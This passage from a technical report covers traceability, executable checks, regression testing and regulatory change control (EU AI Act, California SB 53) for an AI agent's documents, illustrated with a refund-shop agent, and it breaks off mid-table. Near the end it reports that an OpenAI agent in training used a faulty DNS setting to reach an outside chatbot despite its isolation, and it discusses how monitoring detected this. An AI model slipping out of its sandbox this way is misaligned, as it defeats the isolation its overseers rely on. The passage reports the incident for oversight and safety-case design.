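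TRAIL, a program by Mills and colleagues, uses a project's existing links, rather than fixed rules, to learn what a true link looks like. It can then classify any pair of items again after a change. It outperformed seven word-similarity methods on 11 sets of links from six software systems. However, a new agent would provide few links for TRAIL to learn from, and TRAIL would also learn from any that were wrong.

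A link can be up to date while the linked statement is false. If a developer renames `issue_refund`, the link from R3 needs an update but R3 remains true. If the developer raises the limit, R3 becomes false but its link needs no update. Rule-based updates help with the rename, and alerts help with the changed limit.

Alerts don't help with statements that were false from the start, but link recovery may help a little. For example, it would find no match in the shop's code, rota or records for the risk assessment's claim that staff check a sample of refunds every week, which would give somebody a reason to ask about the claim. But a missing match doesn't always mean there is a problem, since R5 has no matching tool either and nothing is wrong with it.

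### People who check suggested links

Most tools leave the final decision to a person because so many of their suggestions are false. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) reports how well people make these decisions. The researchers gave 84 students a small program's 32 requirements and 17 tests, along with a trace matrix whose accuracy they had set in advance. The students could delete links and add missing ones. Of the 544 possible pairs, 23 were true links.

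The researchers scored each matrix by F2, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) and gives recall more weight: F2 = 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*). The changes below are in percentage points.

| Starting matrix | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall | Final F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38 | +34 | 64% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | 58% |
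| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | 51% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2 | −7 | 65% |

Students who received an accurate matrix made it worse on average, lowering F2 by 7 points, while those who received the poorest matrices raised it by 35.5 points. Both groups ended with nearly the same score, which seemed to depend more on the students than on the matrix they started with. The difference in gains is partly because a good matrix has less room for improvement, but a better tool still did little to improve the final recall.

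No student found exactly the right set of links, although at least one student found each true link. The 14 who reported putting the most effort into checking the suggested links did worst. Their recall fell by an average of 24 points because they rejected many true links. Experience made no measurable difference, but few students had much experience, and the students had only about an hour. Professionals who know their own system may do better.

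Language models can make the same mistake. Banerjee and colleagues had one agent criticise GPT-5's suggested links and another revise them. Average precision rose from 18% to 27%, but recall fell from 81% to 67%.

For an agent's documents, deleting a true link is usually worse than keeping a false one. A false link occasionally makes someone check a document unnecessarily, but if R4 loses its link, people might overlook it the next time the limit changes. Reviewers should therefore delete a suggested link only when they are sure it is false, and set aside time to look for missing ones. Since different students found different links, it would also make sense for two people to check the links to spending limits and other safeguards separately.

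### A company that worked without links

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a large telecommunications company that lacked the links it needed, though researchers sometimes assume that large companies have them. The company's testing department felt that product quality didn't reflect the effort it put into testing. To investigate, the researchers needed to connect each business requirement with its tests.

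The company kept no direct links between requirements and tests, so the researchers tried an indirect route from requirements to bug reports, from bug reports to the commits that fixed them, and from those commits to tests. The second step failed because only about 10% of bug reports named a commit. The company's commit message form had a field for the bug report, but in a sample of 50 messages, the form was filled in mostly by automatic tools for other purposes. The researchers abandoned the study.

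Different departments used different systems for requirements, bug reports and code, and connecting them took extra work. Each department had enough links for its own daily tasks, and managers hadn't noticed that the rest were missing. Fucci and colleagues suggest that teams may also have assumed someone else was keeping the links up to date.

Yet the company had thousands of developers, millions of lines of code and, according to the researchers, satisfied customers. The researchers concede that the academic literature may have overstated the need for traceability. The company evidently managed with other ways of sharing knowledge, but without the links it couldn't find out why its testing effort wasn't producing worthwhile results.

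The researchers advise companies to choose which links they need and to schedule their upkeep like any other work. Buying a tool isn't enough. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that products such as IBM DOORS manage requirements and links in one place but don't automatically create the detailed links needed to follow a change into other kinds of design model. Antoniol and colleagues reported in 2017 that methods from research had not effectively reached industry.

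### Which methods suit an agent's documents?

Most of these experiments linked requirements to Java code or tests, so it is largely an inference that the methods would work on an agent's documents. That inference is safer for some documents than for others.

| Document | Finding missing links | Keeping links current |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | By hand | Alert the author when a tool or limit changes |
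| System prompt | By hand, with a language model as a second reader | Alert the author when a tool or business policy changes |
| Instruction file | A language model that reads the code | Update moved or renamed paths automatically, and send alerts for other changes |
| Tool description | Seldom necessary | Alert the developer when the tool's code changes, including any functions it calls |
| Oversight documents | A language model suggests links, and staff confirm them | Send alerts across departments |

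Tool descriptions need the least help with linking, because the software usually stores each one with the function it describes. The checker that Shi and colleagues ran on real MCP tools is direct evidence that a language model can compare a description with its function. The checker tests whether the description is accurate, but does not link it to the prompt or the risk assessment.

Instruction files closely resemble the documentation in the link-recovery studies, so those results probably apply to them. Automatic updates should also work well for file paths, since moving a folder changes its path in the same way whether a link or a sentence refers to it. Ghimire and Damian found that developers corrected only 37% of stale path claims in the same commit as the code change, so there is much room for improvement. Coding agents could record links as they work, but someone would have to check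 the links, because earlier research cited by Banerjee and colleagues shows that agents' descriptions of their own pull requests do not always match the changes.

The refund agent's five rules and three tools make only 15 pairs, which a person can check in a few minutes. Automatic link recovery becomes worthwhile with long prompts or many agents, but it can find links only to the texts it searches. Rule R2, which covers the grounds for a refund, depends on the shop's refund policy, so a program that searches only the code would miss that link.

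A purpose statement is usually short enough to link by hand too. In the closest experiment, reported in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), models linked a software project's goals to discussions among its developers. The researchers had no complete list of correct links, so they could not measure how many the models missed. A company that tries this on its own purpose statement will have the same problem unless it first links a sample by hand.

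Methods that link one text to another are the best comparison for oversight documents. *TVR* (2025) describes a tool for the car industry that checks engineers' links between customer requirements and system requirements and looks for missing links. Fuchß, Schwedt and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Retrieval* that small language models could rule out many pairs of requirements with little loss of recall, but their full method was less precise than older ones. A risk assessment is harder to link than a requirement because it also depends on assumptions that may not appear in any technical document. If the shop began to handle refunds for another company, the only record might be a contract in the sales department. An alert would reach the assessment's author only if somebody had linked the assessment to that contract.

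## Which written rules can be turned into automatic checks?

An alert requires somebody to reread a statement, but a program can test whether some statements hold. A team can run such a program, called an *executable check*, after every change. Statements that name a file or a function are the easiest to check, and statements about what an agent will do in a conversation are among the hardest.

### References that must exist

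Developers originally had to run DOCER, the program that finds outdated names in documentation, by hand. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) describes a version that runs whenever somebody submits a pull request. In the demonstration, a pull request deletes the functions `subtract` and `divide`, but the README still lists both. DOCER posts a comment naming the two functions before anyone merges the change. A warning can be wrong, because a change log, for example, rightly mentions deleted functions. The developer then adds the name to a list of exceptions.

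The warning reaches the person who has just changed the code and still remembers why. But it is only a comment, so the developer can merge the change anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes this kind of advisory review from a gate, which can stop the work. A team could make DOCER a gate, but false alarms would then block good changes. When Treude and Baltes ran DOCER on instruction files, only 64% of the warnings they inspected were clearly right.

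The published tool reads READMEs and wikis, so a team would have to adapt it to instruction files. A simpler check for missing files would also help. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the Codex CLI project contained an instruction to update a deleted document.

*ReqToCode* makes the link between requirements and code part of the program. A generator reads the requirements and creates a named code element for each one. Developers refer to that element in the code that fulfils the requirement and in its tests. If somebody withdraws the requirement, the build tools first show a warning wherever the element appears. After a grace period, the generator deletes the element, and any code that still refers to it no longer compiles. If the refund shop abolished rule R3, its developer would therefore have to revisit the code that enforces the limit.

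This guarantees only that the link exists. A developer could mention R3 beside code that enforces the wrong limit, or omit it from code that should mention it. If the wording of a requirement changes but its name does not, the program still builds. To catch this, the tool, called Ariadne, compares dates and reports when one side of a link has changed more recently than the other, so it would have reported the shop's new limit. So far, Ariadne has been evaluated only by tracing its own requirements, and there are no figures on the errors it has prevented.

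*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a similar comparison for documents that agents read. Vasilopoulos used Claude Code to write a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation, with 34 specification documents that each described one part of it. At the start of a session, a script checks recent commits. If the code for one part has changed but its specification has not, the script adds a warning to the text the agent reads.

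Outdated specifications misled agents on at least two occasions. In the one Vasilopoulos describes, a combat specification still named data fields that the project had replaced, so the agent calculated damage by an obsolete method. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. A warning like the script's would cover the shop's changed limit, which DOCER would miss, but it would also appear after harmless edits. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how often the warnings were right. Even with the script, maintaining the documents took one to two hours a week on a part-time project with one developer.

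### From instruction file to check

None of these methods can tell whether an agent obeys a rule such as "Use pytest". Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a program that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks:

1. It reads each rule together with the headings above it. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests, so a language model rewrites it as a complete sentence that includes this condition.
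2. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, code patterns, the structure of the project, and design principles that need judgement.
3. For commands, code and structure, a coding agent writes a short Python program that tests the rule. For design principles, it writes instructions for a model that will act as judge.
4. The checks run while an agent works. If it tries a forbidden command such as `npm run compile`, a wrapper blocks the command and returns the rule and the permitted alternative. The agent can then correct itself. Design principles produce only warnings.

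Sharma tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. Some agents had only the instruction file, some also received criticism from a second model, and some received the results of the checks. Both kinds of feedback ran for at most five rounds.

| | Instruction file only | Criticism from a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code broke no checked rule | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
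| Bug fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The top row is biased in ContextCov's favor, because compliance was measured with ContextCov's own checks. Agents using ContextCov saw the results of those checks as they worked, and the other agents did not. A model also wrote the study's instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings, and real files may contain vaguer rules. The middle row is better evidence, because each bug fix was judged by the benchmark's own tests, but the gain there is modest and uneven. In pylint, the project with the most checks, agents with only the instruction file fixed three of six bugs and agents with ContextCov fixed none, though six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the difference.

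About one report in six was a false alarm, based on 384 that people inspected. Some false alarms are deliberate, because ContextCov applies ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three rival programs everywhere in the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that this strictness leads people to write clearer rules.

### Policies as limits on tool calls

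The shop's refund agent writes no code, so its checks have to examine its tool calls. Several recent systems translate a written policy into rules that a program applies to each call. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a policy that requires a car assistant to close all windows that are open more than 20% when the air conditioning goes on. A model translates this into a tool to read the window positions, the comparison "> 20", and an action for each window that meets that condition. If the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the rule requires the assistant to close the first two.

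*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles the policies of a simulated airline and shop into a program that checks each of the agent's tool calls. The program relies on facts from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignores anything the agent merely asserts. Among calls that changed something, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks.

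The translation often went wrong. A model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have started. Of the airline's 79 candidate rules, 36.7% had structural faults and only 10 survived. Only five of the shop's 53 candidates survived. Yu and colleagues found most of these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, without running the agent.

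The researchers also replayed the compiled rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. One rule, in a separate set used for development, would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed. A shop with a few months of recorded conversations could test a new rule this way before switching it on. Some legitimate work may still be blocked. In a banking test, the rules blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

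Even a good translation into formal rules depends on how people read the policy. Under a more permissive reading of the airline's clause on customer confirmation, the unprotected agent broke the policy in 36.8% of calls instead of 66.3%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a way to find mistranslations. The method numbers the policy's clauses and links each formal rule to its clause. A translator who sees only the formal rule then puts it back into ordinary language, and the result is compared with the original clause. This would expose a rule that differs in meaning from its clause, but not a clause with two reasonable meanings.

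The rules that convert well into automatic checks concern facts that a computer has on record. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns the policy for the same simulated shop into 17 formal rules. They require, for example, that the customer owns the order, that the agent has read the order's status before changing it, and that goods have been delivered before a return. The refund shop could enforce part of R2 in the same way, because `look_up_order` returns the delivery status, which shows whether a parcel is late. But only the customer knows whether the goods arrived damaged, unless the shop asks for a photograph.

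Laws and governance standards are harder to turn into automatic checks. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract rules from such documents and judge which ones had an objective test. It also counted the rules that were testable from an AI system's inputs and outputs.

| Document | Rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
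| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| All, including a fifth source | 427 | 58.8% | 50 |

Only 50 of the 427 rules (12%) could become tests that send the agent a message and examine the reply. The other testable rules need evidence such as logs, settings or signed statements. For example, to test the shop's claim that staff check refunds every week, a program could look for a weekly log entry, but it couldn't tell whether anyone had read the refunds carefully.

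### Tests rerun after every change

A gate can stop a forbidden refund, but it can't make an agent offer one that the customer is owed. To check that it does, a team needs *regression tests*, which it reruns after each change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Each rule in the prompt can have its own test cases, listed in an extra column of the trace matrix. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically when the model, the prompt template or the underlying documents change. The tests look for broken constraints and do not require identical wording. The shop's new limit shows that a changed tool should trigger them too.

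When a rule changes, rerunning only the tests linked to it may not be enough. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) warns that a new block of instructions can alter behaviour that other blocks govern, and advises rerunning the tests for every block. *CASPER* (2026), which tries to predict which tests are worth rerunning, describes a prompt change that mainly reworded how a coding agent should submit finished work. Performance fell in 28 of 52 groups of tasks. After a change of model, it fell in 13 of 52. Some of these falls may be due to chance, since an agent's results vary from run to run.

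If a team changes the model and the prompts together, it won't know which change caused a failure. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises testing the new model with the old prompts before changing them.

Few teams seem to test this thoroughly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. Most had safeguards such as approval before risky actions, but their tests rarely covered boundary cases, attacks or multi-step failures. *Instruction Bleed* found none of the kinds of regression tests it recommends in the systems it examined.

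A passing test covers only the cases tested and, with a language model, only the runs that took place. An agent that follows a rule in 50 runs out of 50 might still break it about 6% of the time, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 50 runs about once in 20 attempts (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure. Real customers will also phrase their requests in ways that nobody thought to test. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) lists as an open problem how much variation a team should accept before calling a change a regression.

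### Checks that enforce the wrong rule

Many written rules cannot be turned into automatic checks. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences in instruction files that stated a dependency rule, and only 176 of them (49%) could be checked by a program. Some of the others named parts of the software that did not correspond to any folder. Dependency rules are among the more concrete rules that developers write, so the checkable share is probably lower for instruction files as a whole.

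A check can also test something its author never meant. Ghimire and Damian's program reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but for 15 of them the formal version was wrong, even though a researcher had reviewed it. Such errors are easy to miss in review but obvious once the check reports a violation, so someone should read the first few reports before the check can block anything.

A check compiled from an outdated rule enforces that rule. Xu and Wu recall a case in which agents followed an outdated instruction to store money as floating-point numbers, although the existing code used whole cents. A compiled check would have been worse, because it would have rejected correct code even from an agent that had noticed the problem.

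Sharma sees an advantage here, because when a check blocks reasonable work, somebody has to decide whether the work or the rule is wrong, and an agent could propose the correction itself. Agents may do this, but those that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied never proposed correcting an outdated line, even after it had misled them. A stale rule also does not always block work. If the shop had a check compiled from "Never refund more than 50 euros" and the limit rose to 100, the check would not be triggered, because an agent following the same stale rule in its prompt would never attempt a larger refund.

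### Checking a statement on the day it is written

Most tools that look for drift, including DOCER and the session warning in *Codified Context*, respond only to changes, so they would miss a statement that was false from the start. Such statements accounted for most of the broken dependency rules and wrong file paths that Ghimire and Damian found.

Later checks are still necessary because many of the wrong paths were right at first. Ghimire and Damian recommend a checker that runs whenever the code or the instruction file changes. That one checker is enough to catch both paths that were wrong when written and paths that became wrong later.

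A rule can be worth keeping even if the code violates it on the day the check is introduced. The team that banned the MUI library was still removing it from its code. A check that failed on any use of MUI would have blocked all work until the last use was gone, and the team would probably have switched it off. The check could instead record the 132 existing uses and fail only if the number rises. Ghimire and Damian also conclude that such tools must allow for known exceptions and unfinished migrations. They cite a project in which a check of this sort ran with every build and developers fixed the violations before each release. This agrees with prediction 6, that teams repair mismatches when the check is part of their daily work.

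### Two checks for the refund agent

The shop can test whether its texts agree with its code about the refund limit:

```python
import re
from pathlib import Path
from refund_tool import MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER

TEXTS = ["purpose.md", "system_prompt.md", "tools.json", "risk_assessment.md"]

def test_texts_give_the_current_limit():
    wrong = []
    for name in TEXTS:
        amounts = re.findall(r"(\d+) euros", Path(name).read_text())
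        if not amounts or any(int(a) != MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER for a in amounts):
            wrong.append(name)
    assert not wrong, f"Limit missing or out of date in: {wrong}"
```

When the developer raised the limit to 100 euros, this test would have failed and listed all four files. It would also have failed if he had doubled the limit by accident. The test is crude, and a sentence about a 5-euro delivery charge would make it fail, but it takes a fraction of a second and can run whenever anyone edits the code or the texts.

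The shop could avoid some of the copying. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that each keep their own version of a policy, so a new threshold is added to two versions but not the third. It proposes generating all three from one source. The shop could fill in the number in R3 and in the tool description from `MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER`. It should not do this with the risk assessment, because a larger possible loss needs someone's judgement as well as a new number.

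Matching texts do not prove that the agent behaves correctly, so the other check tries it out on both sides of the limit:

```python
CASES = [(MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER, "issue_refund"),
         (MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER + 1, "hand_to_staff")]

def test_agent_at_the_limit():      # covers R3, R4 and A4
    for amount, expected in CASES:
        for _ in range(50):
            order = make_late_order(total=200)
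            calls = run_agent(f"Order {order.id} came late. "
                              f"Please refund {amount} euros.")
            actions = [c for c in calls if c != "look_up_order"]
            assert actions == [expected]
```

The shop would have to write `make_late_order`, which creates a test order, and `run_agent`, which runs the conversation without paying real money and returns the names of the tools the agent used. The test takes its amounts from the code, so it stays current when the limit changes. If the limit were 100 euros and R3 still had 50, the agent would pass a 100-euro request to staff, and the test would fail.

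If a rule sends customers to staff when they ask for too much, its tests need both an excessive amount and an acceptable one. An agent that sent every customer to staff would pass a test that used only excessive amounts. The two kinds of test can give different results. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) translates access policies into executable rules, which passed 98.9% of negative tests but only 82.2% of positive ones.

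As written, the test allows no failures in 100 conversations. An agent that is right in 99% of conversations would pass only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the shop may want to allow one or two unnecessary handovers. Running 100 conversations also takes time and money, so the shop would probably run this test only before it releases a change.

Neither check covers the first clause of the purpose statement, "The agent answers customers' questions about their orders." The shop can test some examples, such as whether the agent gives the right delivery status. But a customer may ask whether the toy in her order is safe for a two-year-old, and somebody has to decide whether that is a question about the order and what would count as an answer. A language model could grade the replies, as ContextCov does for design principles, but it would apply its own standard for a good answer, so the shop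 would have to compare the model's grades with those of staff who read some of the same conversations.

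## When an agent changes, which documents must change and who must approve?

For "high-risk" systems, the European Union's AI Act specifies which documents must change and who must approve. California's SB 53 covers part of this for companies that train the largest models. The refund agent probably falls under neither law, so the shop has to write its own procedure. It can still learn from both laws, because both define which changes are important enough to reopen an approval.

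### What the EU AI Act requires

According to *AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, a system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Those purposes include employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing.

The *provider* is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Three of its duties for a high-risk system concern change:

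- Under Article 11, it must write technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date.
- It must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 43* page makes clear that this applies even if the current user simply goes on using the system.

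Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition of a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The Act's explanatory passage on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page is broader. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change *may* affect compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture.

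These duties do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them and set new dates. The EU published that law on 24 July, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports, and it took effect three days later.

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
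| Purposes listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | The first significant change to their design after the rules start |

A provider may keep selling new units of an older type as long as the design stays the same. For agents, this exemption could end quickly, because developers may change the prompt, tools or model every month. A provider that relies on it would need dated copies of the agent's design to show that nothing significant had changed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says a substantial modification ends the exemption, although the Act's article refers to "significant changes in their designs". Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance.

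### When does a new prompt or tool change the purpose?

The Act defines a system's intended purpose, including the "specific context and conditions of use", by the provider's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. The system prompt is not one of the listed documents. On a literal reading, editing the prompt therefore does not change the intended purpose, even if it changes the agent's behaviour a lot, unless a listed document reproduces the prompt. The edit could still be a substantial modification if it affects compliance.

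A detailed purpose statement can have the opposite effect. The shop's statement P includes the 50-euro limit, which is arguably a condition of use. If the agent were high-risk, raising the limit to 100 euros might therefore change its intended purpose. A shop whose statement read "may make small refunds" could raise the limit without that risk. The definition gives providers a reason to write vague purpose statements, which are harder to check.

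The Commission's draft guidelines may limit this a little. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* reports that providers must describe the intended use consistently in all their materials and describe the various uses of a multi-purpose system.

Adding one tool and one sentence can clearly give an agent a new purpose. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent read customers' payment records and adds this line to the prompt: "Offer payment by instalments to customers who are likely to pay." The agent would now be judging creditworthiness, which would put it on or near the high-risk list even if nobody had edited P. If the shop had bought the agent from a supplier, the shop might become responsible for the assessment. datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a company can take on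 a provider's duties by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

In other cases, it is less clear whether a change is a substantial modification. For example, a recruitment agent that drafts rejection letters for staff to send might be given an email tool, so that it could reject candidates itself. Its stated purpose, "helps staff choose candidates", would be the same, but staff would have less chance to correct a mistake, so the agent might no longer meet the Act's requirement for human oversight.

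Official guidance does not yet settle such cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were open for consultation until 23 June, include a section on intended purpose. The Commission's AI Office was still drafting separate guidelines on substantial modification in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from the research centre CERRE.

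### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The shop does not develop such models, but its model supplier may.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

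Smaller frontier developers must publish a "transparency report" but do not need a framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The report gives a model's intended uses and restrictions, and developers must publish it no later than they release the model. A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". The law also does not say when a modified model needs a new report. Instead, large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when one is needed. Developers therefore set their own threshold, but outsiders can check whether they follow it.

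SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would not cover a company that knowingly described a planned safeguard as an existing one, but it might cover a company that didn't know its description had gone out of date. The second company could still be breaking its duty to follow the framework.

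The California law lets a company change its framework and publish the new text up to 30 days later. But under the EU law, a substantially modified system counts as a new one, so the assessment must be done before the system is used.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws, and the company expects to update it as its processes and the rules change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews it at least every 12 months and must update it if a model's abilities change materially or "new integrations raise risk". An integration connects the model to other software, so adding one is similar to adding a tool to an agent.

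### Following the links from a change

Whatever the law requires, somebody has to find the texts that a change affects. *Impact analysis* does this by following trace links:

1. Start with the changed item and list everything linked to it.
2. Check whether each item on the list is still true and complete.
3. If the change alters what an item says or means, add that item's own links to the list. Otherwise, go no further from there.
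4. Continue until the list contains no unchecked items, then rerun the tests linked to everything that changed.

Step 3 keeps the work manageable. Suppose every item has four links. Following every link for three steps leads to 4 + 12 + 36 = 52 items. If the change affects only one item in four, and the search continues only from the affected items, the total is about 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

This shortcut fails if people look only at the wording. When the shop raises its refund limit, the text of rule R4 can stay the same, but the rule now applies to different requests. Someone who stopped after seeing that the text was unchanged would miss the linked statement A4, which says that staff decide every refund above 50 euros.

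NASA recommends using trace links to find the designs, documents, code and tests that a changed requirement affects. It also advises projects to put one team member in charge of the matrix that records these links, since keeping it current can take a lot of work. The guidance includes no measurements. In an experiment by Mäder and Egyed, people with trace links solved maintenance tasks faster and more often correctly. This offers some support for using the links, but the tasks involved code, not approval documents.

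Impact analysis works poorly for additions because a new tool has no links to follow yet. Somebody has to read the purpose statement and the risk assessment in full, looking for sentences that the tool contradicts and risks that the documents leave out.

### Approving changes in advance

A team can also agree beforehand which changes need no further approval. The US Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices under a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

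The EU has a similar exception in Article 43. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This exception is for systems that "continue to learn" after entering service, but an agent does not learn when a developer edits its prompt. The general definition of substantial modification may exempt the edit anyway, since it excludes changes the provider planned in the original assessment.

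The refund shop's plan could be three sentences long:

- Developers may reword a rule without changing a number, a condition or a tool, if all tests still pass.
- They may set the refund limit anywhere from 25 to 60 euros, if they correct every linked text the same day.
- All other changes need approval.

The plan should give a fixed range for the limit, not a percentage. If increases of up to 10% needed no approval, eight of them could raise the limit from 50 to 107 euros (50 × 1.1⁸).

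An advance plan can be wrong from the start, for instance if its author assumes that rewording is harmless. The coding agent in *CASPER* did worse on many tasks after a prompt change that was mostly rewording, so the shop should approve rewording only on condition that the tests pass.

American and European regulators accept such plans, but their rules aren't evidence that planned changes cause fewer mistakes than changes reviewed one at a time.

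### Tying an approval to exact copies

A signature on a risk assessment does not show which prompt the signer had in mind. A *versioned approval* does, because it lists the exact copies that the person approved. It can identify each file by a *hash*, a code that a program computes from the file's contents. If someone changes even a comma, the hash changes too. The shop's record might look like this, with shortened hashes:

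```yaml
approved: 1 December 2026, head of customer service
purpose.md:          hash 7c1e
system_prompt.md:    hash a09f
tools.json:          hash 41bd
refund_tool.py:      hash e263
risk_assessment.md:  hash 0d5a
model:               vendor's version name, tests passed 30 November
```

A program can recompute the hashes whenever the agent starts and raise an alarm if any hash differs from the approved one. When the developer changed the refund limit in the code without editing any text, the hash of `refund_tool.py` would have changed, so the approval would no longer have matched the agent.

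AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends keeping prompts, tool permissions and safety settings in a versioned store, and requiring a documented reason and sign-off for changes to the live system. It also suggests regularly comparing the development, test and live versions, since small differences can accumulate over months. It gives no figures on how well these practices work.

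Such a record could have caught the withdrawn instructions that reached Grok in July 2025, but only if the hash covered more than the prompt file.

A customer can't compute the hash of a hosted model or of an outside service that a tool calls, and the recorded version name won't always change when the model or service does. Rerunning a few tests every week would help detect these changes. Any edit to a hashed file also changes its hash, so correcting a comma cancels the approval just as doubling a limit does. A plan made in advance can solve this by letting a developer renew the approval after harmless edits.

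### OpenAI's stage reviews and safety cases

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model can enter the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Use | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
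| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for real work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own training, filters and later investigations |

The reviews take place because the model's environment is about to change, even if the model stays the same. Once staff use a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk. Before staff start using the model, the company tests how it behaves and how easily it can be monitored, partly by replaying records of staff using its coding agent. Giving the refund agent an email tool is a small change of the same kind.

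OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The board committee's oversight is important because the leaders who approve a model's release also run the company that wants to release it.

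In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Approval would therefore not automatically last for the whole run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them.

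Eight days before that proposal, an OpenAI agent in training used a faulty DNS setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours had passed. A safety case describing that environment as cut off from the internet would have been false. A review at the next change of stage would have come too late, because the model was still in research. OpenAI needed its monitoring to find the fault, so a safety case should identify which running check supports each claim and who must act when that check fails.

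### Four changes to the refund agent

The table shows these methods applied to four changes, each made to the original agent with its 50-euro limit. In the first, a developer rewords R4 as "Pass any request above your refund limit to a member of staff."

| Change | Affected links | Tests to rerun | Documents to revise | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
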